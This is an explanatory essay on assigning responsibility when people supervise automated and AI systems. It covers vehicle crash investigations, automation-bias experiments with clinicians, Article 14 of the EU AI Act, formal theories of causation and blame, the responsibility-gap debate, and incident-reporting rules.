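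Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A technician who typed commands quickly could trigger a software fault that delivered radiation while the display showed that it had not. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the problem was discovered slowly, after months of inquiry, before the public heard of it. After a sudden, widely reported accident, people look for a culprit before anyone has read the logs. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

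These cases show how operators can end up being blamed, but Elish does not measure how often that blame is unfair. An investigator who assumes that every blamed operator is a scapegoat may excuse someone who ignored a clear duty.

### Supervisors who ignored a clear duty

Two crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the stationary car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph and killed both drivers. Neither Ford braked or steered before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the Philadelphia driver's failure to respond to impairment, speeding and disengagement from driving,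 probably because of phone use and overreliance on the system.

The hardest of the five questions to answer in the Philadelphia case is whether the driver had enough time to react. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them from the Ford driver until late. But she was driving at 72 mph, 27 mph over the limit. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 123 metres from 72 mph. Speeding therefore took away much of the time she might have had, and her impairment and phone use probably took away more. The automation did not make her speed, drive impaired or use her phone.

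Ford's design still contributed to the risk. Its monitoring camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in line with the road. In San Antonio, the car's own screen distracted the driver, and brief glances at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so someone could look mostly at the screen without triggering an alert. That is a good reason to change the system, and it makes the San Antonio driver's inattention easier to understand. It excuses the Philadelphia driver much less, because she needed no alert to know that she should not drive while impaired.

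If the complaint is accurate, the detective in Robert Dillon's case is a better candidate for blame than many operators, because he had almost nine months to check a lead and his own file contained contrary evidence. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake, but Uber had rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Experiments on human supervision measure different things. Trust is what people feel or report about a system. Agreement, often called reliance, is how often they follow it. Accuracy is how often their final decision is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, so a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether people catch errors.

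Even the accuracy of the final decisions can mislead as a measure of supervision. Suppose a program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. One supervisor accepts everything and catches no errors, yet 95 per cent of the final decisions are right. Another corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overturns 40 correct outputs, so accuracy falls to 94 per cent. The second supervisor may still be better if the program's errors are deadly and the false alarms only waste time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

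### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The classic medical experiment dates from before doctors widely used language models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also saw AI predictions, some from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians were also shown saliency maps meant to explain the predictions.

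Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

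Explanations reduced the damage from biased advice by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study could not show that they helped. The explanations for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. An explanation that highlights irrelevant areas is useful to an investigator but seems to be a poor warning for a busy clinician. The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians with real patients might look more carefully or have less time to look.

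Later studies of image explanations are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain that could be due to chance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, right or wrong.

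In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Diagnostic accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher among those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than among those without AI (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than among those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

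The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their other figures give this little support. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 per cent with the standard answer. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave the standard answer. Radiologists repeated the model's errors most often when it gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80 per cent of the radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis.

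Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts realistic tasks found weaker effects or none. Some experiments may therefore overstate the effect, though this concern applies less to Dratsch's study, in which the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task.

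### Doctors who received faulty advice

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training in AI protects doctors from relying on its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

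The group with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Both groups used AI, so the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

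### Face matching and military targets

People who compare faces for a living get 10 to 20 per cent of pairs wrong even in good conditions, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Adding a person to an accurate system may therefore make its decisions worse. Mueller and colleagues gave volunteers the output of an algorithm that made no errors on the test faces, and told them that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar ones. Every volunteer still made mistakes. Those who saw the algorithm's verdict without a similarity score also became more inclined to call two faces a match. Even a supervisor who knows that an algorithm is nearly perfect has to decide whether to overrule it when they disagree with it.

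Time pressure probably makes supervisors rely more on automation. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports this effect in its title, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the wider evidence on time pressure as mixed. An inquiry should therefore measure how much time the supervisor had, but should not assume that a lack of time explains the error.

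Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to tell which it was, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice.

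Military education may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task before they saw any advice, so they had less reason to change their minds. They got 77 per cent correct in practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public. The public had also taken the test three years before the cadets. A cadet answering a survey for a little course credit is in a very different position from an officer with hundreds of targets to approve.

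Ignoring a correct machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Changes that helped people catch errors

One promising change is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 online volunteers and an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared alongside the faces. In the other, people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. In the second condition, the share of all decisions in which people accepted wrong advice fell from 2.12 to 0.9 per cent, and the share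 in which they rejected correct advice fell from 5.58 to 4.01 per cent.

The method has a serious gap because it misses cases in which the person and the AI independently make the same mistake. This happened in another 1.92 per cent of decisions, which nobody rechecked because there was no disagreement. Out of 10,000 decisions, about 282 would agree with a wrong AI answer, compared with 212 when the advice was visible from the start. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. An organisation that uses this method should also recheck a random sample of cases in which the person and the AI agree.

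In another of the experiments, volunteers could request advice. They did so in about 27 per cent of trials, usually when they were unsure. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Showing evidence against an AI's answer can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the warnings only in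 combination, so it does not show which one worked. The traffic light would stay green if all the models shared a mistake, much as the face-matching method fails when the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

Planted errors give supervisors practice and show how many errors they catch. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced deliberate failures in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not completely eliminate over-reliance on it. In live use, an organisation must be able to withdraw every planted error before it reaches a patient or a suspect.

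The results can also help a later inquiry. Suppose a hospital planted 20 wrong doses in the month before an accident and its pharmacists caught eight. Their true detection rate was probably between about 19 and 64 per cent. Even a rate of 64 per cent would be a reason to doubt the hospital's claim that pharmacists were an adequate safeguard.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

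- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties start on the same delayed dates as the Act's logging rules. These duties cover information, skill and authority fairly well, and the stop function gives overseers one alternative. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for each decision. A company could supply good training and a stop button, then assign overseers so many cases that they have no time to use either.

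The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, and the evidence suggests that awareness is not enough. The Pakistani physicians had learned to evaluate AI critically and still did worse when given flawed advice. In a legal analysis of the clause, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should address the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness. They propose that the technical standards written for the Act draw on research into how people work with AI. Those standards would be a sensible place to require independent first judgements or tests with planted errors, since Article 14 already allows providers to build oversight measures into the system.

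For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses half of all false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only a quarter. But two people may well find the same lookalike convincing, so they will usually both miss more than a quarter. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

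Human overseers can probably meet the wording of Article 14 and still miss many errors. A regulator could therefore ask providers to report what share of wrong outputs trained overseers catch and what share of correct ones they overturn, when working at normal speed and with errors as rare as in real use. After an accident, investigators could use the first figure to estimate how likely another trained person would have been to miss the same kind of error.

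## Deciding who is responsible

Even if most trained people would have missed the same error, someone may still have to answer for it, such as the manager who gave staff nine seconds per case. An inquiry first has to define "responsible", because people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose a program suggests too high a dose of a drug, a doctor signs the order and a nurse injects it. All three are causally responsible, which only means that they helped cause the overdose. A broken scale can be causally responsible too. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and the nurse probably deserves none if the order looked normal.

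Role responsibility comes with a job. A head pharmacist has to make sure that someone checks high doses, and neglects that duty by letting the checks lapse for a month, even if no patient is harmed. Legal responsibility means liability, which can exist without blame. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) reported that large companies such as Volvo intended to accept strict liability for self-driving cars.

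### The but-for test

To establish causal responsibility, lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular fault. This test works well in an invented case where a hospital's dosing program suggests twice the right dose of a heart drug because of a mistake in its drug table. The doctor signs without reading the figure, and the pharmacist dispenses the tablets without checking it. The patient would have been safe if the program had been right, if the doctor had corrected it or if the pharmacist had phoned the doctor, so each of the three failures passes the test. The reason for the program's error makes no difference here, since the pharmacist could have stopped the dose regardless.

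The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. In another invented case, a driverless shuttle travelling at 30 km/h brakes for a man 15 metres ahead. A software update has halved the brake pressure, and a garage has left in worn brake pads that grip half as well as good ones.

| Brake pressure | Pads | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Good | 10 m | Stops in time |
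| Halved | Good | 20 m | Hits the man at 15 km/h |
| Full | Worn | 20 m | Hits the man at 15 km/h |
| Halved | Worn | 40 m | Hits the man at 24 km/h |

The software company can truthfully say that the shuttle would have hit the man even without the update, because of the pads, and the garage can truthfully say that the update would have caused the collision even if the pads had been good. By the but-for test, neither fault caused the collision, although the shuttle would have stopped in time if both companies had done their jobs.

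Legal scholars have a better test for such cases, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a fault is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the fault. The update, the speed and the distance were together enough to produce a collision, but the speed and the distance alone were not, so the update is a cause. The pads are also a cause by the same reasoning.

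Halpern (2014) objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the test never defines "enough". In one example, a woman drinks poisoned tea, but someone shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still look like enough to kill her, so the test seems to count the poisoner as a cause of her death, even though the shooter killed her.

### Actual causation

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, have a more exact definition. Investigators first list the relevant factors and write down how each depends on the others. A factor is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

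- The factor and the harm both really occurred.
- Under some setting of the other factors, changing this one would prevent the harm and leaving it alone would not.
- The factor includes nothing superfluous. If a driver sneezed and ran a red light, the sneeze does not become part of the cause.

In the shuttle case, investigators can imagine that the pads were good. Whether the shuttle hit the man would then depend on the update, so the update is a cause. If they instead imagine full brake pressure, the outcome would depend on the pads, so the pads are a cause too.

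The second condition also rules out faults that never had the chance to do damage. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though it would have been decisive if Suzy had not thrown. To be a cause, it would still have to produce the harm in that imagined case after investigators set the steps in between back to what really happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so with that step restored and Suzy not throwing, the bottle would not break.

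This works only if the model includes which rock hit. If it includes only the throws, both children count as causes. An inquiry therefore needs a log with reliable times, and it should look closely at who chose the factors. If an analysis of the Tempe crash had no factor for Uber's decision to remove the second operator, that decision could not count as a cause. Halpern sees this dependence on the model as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. That is reasonable as long as both sides can examine the model.

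### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how close a cause came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on this factor alone. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote decided the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has degree 1.

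In the overdose case, correcting any one of the three failures, by the program, the doctor or the pharmacist, would have prevented the harm, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each. In the shuttle case, preventing the collision would have taken both new pads and a new update, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each of those two faults. An engineer can use k directly, since it is the number of other repairs that would have been needed as well.

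The degree of responsibility also depends on how the harm is described. Suppose the man died but would have survived a collision at 15 km/h. Each fault was then decisive for his death and has degree 1 for it, but only degree 1/2 for the collision.

The degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, because each is worked out separately for a single factor. They add up to 3 in the overdose case, 1 in the collision and about 1.8 in the 11–0 election, so they are a poor way to divide damages. If the overdose cost the patient $90,000, a degree of 1 for each of three parties does not mean that each should pay $90,000.

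Chockler and Halpern point out that American law often assigns responsibility differently. A wrongdoer's responsibility may stay the same even if someone else was also at fault, and under joint and several liability the victim can recover the full sum from whichever wrongdoer can afford it. Juries that divide fault into percentages, as in the Benavides lawsuit over a Tesla crash, can also consider how badly each party behaved. The formula ignores this, along with the size of each party's contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another adds 100 and the porch collapses under the total, both get the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving factors different weights in such cases, but somebody then has to choose the weights.

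*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead compares the parties within one case, using a value related to the Shapley shares that divide a model's output between its inputs. Shapley shares always add up to the whole, so they look more suitable for damages. But they give each of three faults one third whether all three had to occur or any one would have been enough, which hides the difference that matters most for the repair.

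### What each person could have known

Someone can be decisive in causing a harm and still deserve little blame if they had no reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but none of them knows who has the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

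Suppose the doctor in the overdose case believed that the program was wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions and that the pharmacist missed half of such errors. The doctor's degree of blame for signing the prescription without reading it is then 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. Suppose instead that the hospital had emailed its doctors that morning about mistakes in the drug table. A doctor who had read the email should have put the chance of an error at perhaps one in five, which raises the degree of blame to 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, 200 times as high. Legal responsibility may depend on what the doctor actually believed or on what the doctor ought to have believed, and lawyers will argue over which applies. Emails, alerts and training records are the evidence for both.

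Oddly, the doctor's degree of blame also falls when the doctor trusts the pharmacist to catch errors, and the pharmacist's falls when the pharmacist trusts the doctor. If a hospital added five more people to check each prescription, everyone's degree of blame could shrink towards zero while each left the work to the others. Role responsibility helps correct this, because a doctor has a duty to read the dose before signing, no matter who checks it next.

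### The argument that nobody is to blame

In both invented cases, people could have prevented the harm. But some philosophers argue that learning machines will create a responsibility gap. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over what happened and could foresee it.
2. Nobody can control or foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
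3. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is to blame.

The best-known version comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by giving instructions on what to expect. Someone who burns a house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift's owner gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so the manufacturer cannot prevent them all.

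Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war by asking who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon, for reasons of its own, bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they can no more control a weapon that learns from experience than parents can control their grown children. Armies hold an officer responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer when a weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to bear full responsibility.

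Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so morality and law have to adapt. Sparrow instead thinks using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He grants that the weapons of 2007 still resembled artillery. The Patriot and Minab cases are also poor examples of the gap, since engineers wrote the Patriot's criteria by hand and officials say people made the decision in Minab.

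### Whether anyone has control and foresight

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that being in command can make a superior responsible. An officer who cannot predict a weapon's next target can still decide whether to use it near a town, how long to leave it on and when to withdraw it. It is fair to blame the officer for choosing to send an unpredictable weapon to a place full of civilians, even though, as Sparrow would reply, the officer did not choose the target. Manufacturers make similar choices, and Matthias admits in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

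*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts two standards for how much a person must foresee to be blamed. Intention requires that the person actually knew the particular facts, while negligence requires only that the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. The argument for a responsibility gap is much stronger under the standard of intention. Suppose a company runs 1,000 shuttle trips a day and knows that the software brakes too late on one trip in 100,000. It cannot say which trip will fail, but it can expect a failure about every 100 days, which gives it a reason to lower the speed or stop the service. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but the company has reason to act on them without that guarantee.

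These replies don't resolve cases where everyone took reasonable care and the machine did harm anyway, or cases where the law requires intention. Davey writes that prosecutors have to show intention to convict someone of a war crime, and a commander who is merely careless about a weapon's errors may not have that intention. The UN mission's finding about Minab rested on recklessness, but a criminal court might require more.

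Explaining a model's failure after a first accident does not make anyone responsible for that accident, because it gives nobody control in hindsight, but it can make someone responsible for the next one. Once engineers have explained why a shuttle brakes late for people in wheelchairs, another such collision is foreseeable, and a company that kept running the shuttles unchanged would be to blame. An explanation that a company finds before release has the same effect, which gives a cynical company a reason not to look for one. Regulators can remove that reason by treating a failure to investigate as a fault in itself.

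Explanations can also move blame to the wrong person. If a hospital's screen shows a saliency map, the supplier may argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. But Jabbour and colleagues could not show that such maps protected clinicians from biased advice, so the argument deserves little weight unless the supplier has tested its own display. If an untested map were enough to shift blame, a supplier could easily make the doctor a moral crumple zone by adding one.

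Records of what people knew and did are often more useful. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that decisions involving AI can be easier to trace than human ones, because the system can record which information it considered and which options it rejected. The audit trail then provides evidence against a commander rather than giving the commander an excuse. This is a good point about what such systems could do, but the evidence helps only if the army keeps the records and lets someone outside the chain of command see them.

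### Four gaps with different remedies

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. It distinguishes four gaps and argues that ordinary bureaucracies could produce some of them long before machine learning. The table combines the paper's examples with possible remedies and the effect a better explanation of the model would have.

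| Gap | Example | Possible remedy | Effect of explaining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame | A crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Before use, name someone with enough knowledge and authority to prevent harm | Leaves the gap for a first accident, but can close it for a repeat |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Training, and systems the doctor understands well enough to discuss | Narrows the gap if the explanation is faithful and the doctor understands it |
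| Public accountability: officials cannot explain their decisions to the public | An agency relies on a private contractor's system | Contracts that give the agency and its auditors access | Moves the gap to the contractor if the explanation stays secret |
| Active responsibility: people do not see or act on their duty to prevent harm | A manager looks only at the technical benefits | Education, clear duties and support for staff who object | Leaves the gap |

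The paper argues that an explainable model is neither sufficient nor necessary to deal with these gaps. It may not be sufficient because experts might need months to understand a complex system's behaviour, which would be too late to act on what they learned. It is sometimes unnecessary because people can be to blame for using a system they know to be unpredictable. For example, a manager at a car company who puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads cannot use the lack of an explanation as an excuse, because it was a reason not to put the vehicle there.

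Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole organisation, including its people, for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. For each of its relevant actions, at least one person should understand the system's capabilities and limits and know that they may have to answer for that action. An inquiry can easily check the second requirement by asking for that person's name and the date they accepted the task. If the company cannot supply either, it had a gap in responsibility before the accident, and its managers are responsible for leaving it open.

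### Whether the gap is rare, harmless or welcome

Other philosophers doubt that there is much of a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who worry about the gap to say more exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. Kiener (2025) thinks that AI creates the opposite problem, an abundance of responsible people. That fits the overdose case well, where three parties were each fully responsible and the practical danger is that each will blame the other two.

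Ordinary people don't seem to see a responsibility gap either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged who had caused a harm involving people and AI. They assigned a good deal of causality even to a person with minimal control over the system. The paper takes this as evidence against the responsibility gap, but the experiments show only whom people hold responsible, and those people may be wrong. This tendency could lead a jury to blame a safety driver who had no time to react.

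Some people accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can live with them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges and buildings also sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and spread it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. Both points seem right. The comparison with bridges works for harms that remain after proper care, but it does not excuse a company from showing that it took proper care.

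John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option is terrible, as when a hospital has too few ventilators, letting a machine choose could spare a person from carrying the burden of that choice for life. But much of the burden would move to whoever sets the machine's rules. That burden might be lighter, since someone writing general rules doesn't have to look at a particular patient.

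Victims may still need compensation when nobody is to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold an AI agent or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. A fund attached to the agent could pay victims even if its owner had disappeared. The fund would not satisfy Sparrow, because there would still be nobody to hold responsible.

### What the people affected are owed

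When a patient dies, the family usually wants to know why, as well as whom to blame. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that responsibility involves both the person who acts, who needs to know what they are doing, and the person affected, who may demand reasons. Humans therefore have to be able to explain decisions they made with AI. A technical explanation of the model is useful if it helps them do this, but it cannot replace their own. Sparrow similarly claims that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons.

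This duty to give reasons applies even if everyone took proper care. Suppose the program's drug table contained an error that no reasonable test would have found. The hospital would still owe the family an explanation of why it bought the program, what checks it relied on, how those checks failed and what it has changed. Only a small part of that explanation concerns the model, and most families would see a list of the inputs that most affected the dose as an evasion.

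Giving a full account is hard because so many people and things contribute to an AI system. Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the problem of many hands. One company may have collected the data, another trained the model and a third made a faulty sensor, and some of the programmers may have left years ago. Without records of who did what and when, nobody can honestly tell a victim's family who was responsible. Coeckelbergh also questions whether society should automate decisions that take effect too quickly for anyone to give reasons first. An anti-missile system may justify such automation, but its owners should be prepared to explain afterwards why they let it fire without human approval.

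### Duties and the evidence of a breach

An inquiry can avoid many of these disputes by first asking what each party had a duty to do before and during the incident, and then looking for evidence that they did not do it. A breach does not by itself establish causal responsibility. Uber broke its own policy by not testing Rafaela Vasquez for alcohol and drugs after the crash, but that failure cannot have caused the crash. Investigators therefore have to ask, for each breach, whether proper conduct would have prevented the harm, alone or together with other changes.

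The table lists reasonable duties for the developer that builds a system, the deployer that uses it, the operator who supervises it and the regulator that oversees all three. The law makes only some of these duties binding, and which ones depends on the country and the kind of system.

| Party | Duty | Evidence that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system in the conditions it will meet | Test plans that leave out common situations, such as people crossing away from crosswalks |
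| Developer | Tell buyers about known failures and limits | Internal reports of a failure that the manual does not mention |
| Developer | Make the system record enough to reconstruct a failure | Missing entries in the log; design notes about what not to save |
| Deployer | Use the system only for suitable tasks, with its safeguards on | Contracts, settings and a list of disabled safety functions |
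| Deployer | Give operators enough time, training and authority | Staff rotas, cases per hour, and what happened to people who overruled the system |
| Deployer | Act on warnings and near misses | Dated complaints with no reply or change |
| Operator | Watch the system and check its output as the job requires | Video, screen records, and contrary evidence in the case file |
| Operator | Report errors and disclose doubts to whoever decides next | Messages, and facts left out of a warrant application |
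| Regulator | Set conditions for use and check that companies meet them | Permits without conditions; inspections that never took place |
| Regulator | Obtain the records after an accident and act on them | Late or missing requests for data; similar accidents after the first report |

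## Getting the facts disclosed to regulators and courts

Much of the evidence of a breach belongs to the company that may have committed it. Reporting rules require some companies to tell a regulator about an accident without being asked. An injured person usually has to sue and then persuade a court to order the company to hand over its records.

### Who must report, and how soon

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Unlike the NTSB, it can order recalls. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver watches the road. The table compares the order with Article 73 of the EU AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices.

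| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, serious crashes | 106 named companies, to NHTSA | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For self-driving systems, also a towed vehicle | 5 days |
| US crash order, minor crashes | The same companies, for self-driving systems only | Most other crashes with property damage | 15th of the next month |
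| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US device rules, manufacturers | Manufacturers, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and faults likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
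| US device rules, hospitals | Hospitals, to the manufacturer and, for deaths, also to the FDA | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |

Under the crash order, the five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a lawsuit or a news story that nobody has verified. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. If the window were much shorter, a company could avoid reporting a crash because its software had handed control back just before impact.

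Only the medical device rules cover close calls. If a dosing program doubled a dose and a pharmacist caught the error, the manufacturer might still have to report it. But the rules don't cover decision-support software that US law excludes from its definition of a medical device. Doctors' offices have no duty to report, although hospitals do.

### What the US crash reports leave out

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA's staff see all three, and the agency can reject the request. But outsiders need these items to work out why a car crashed.

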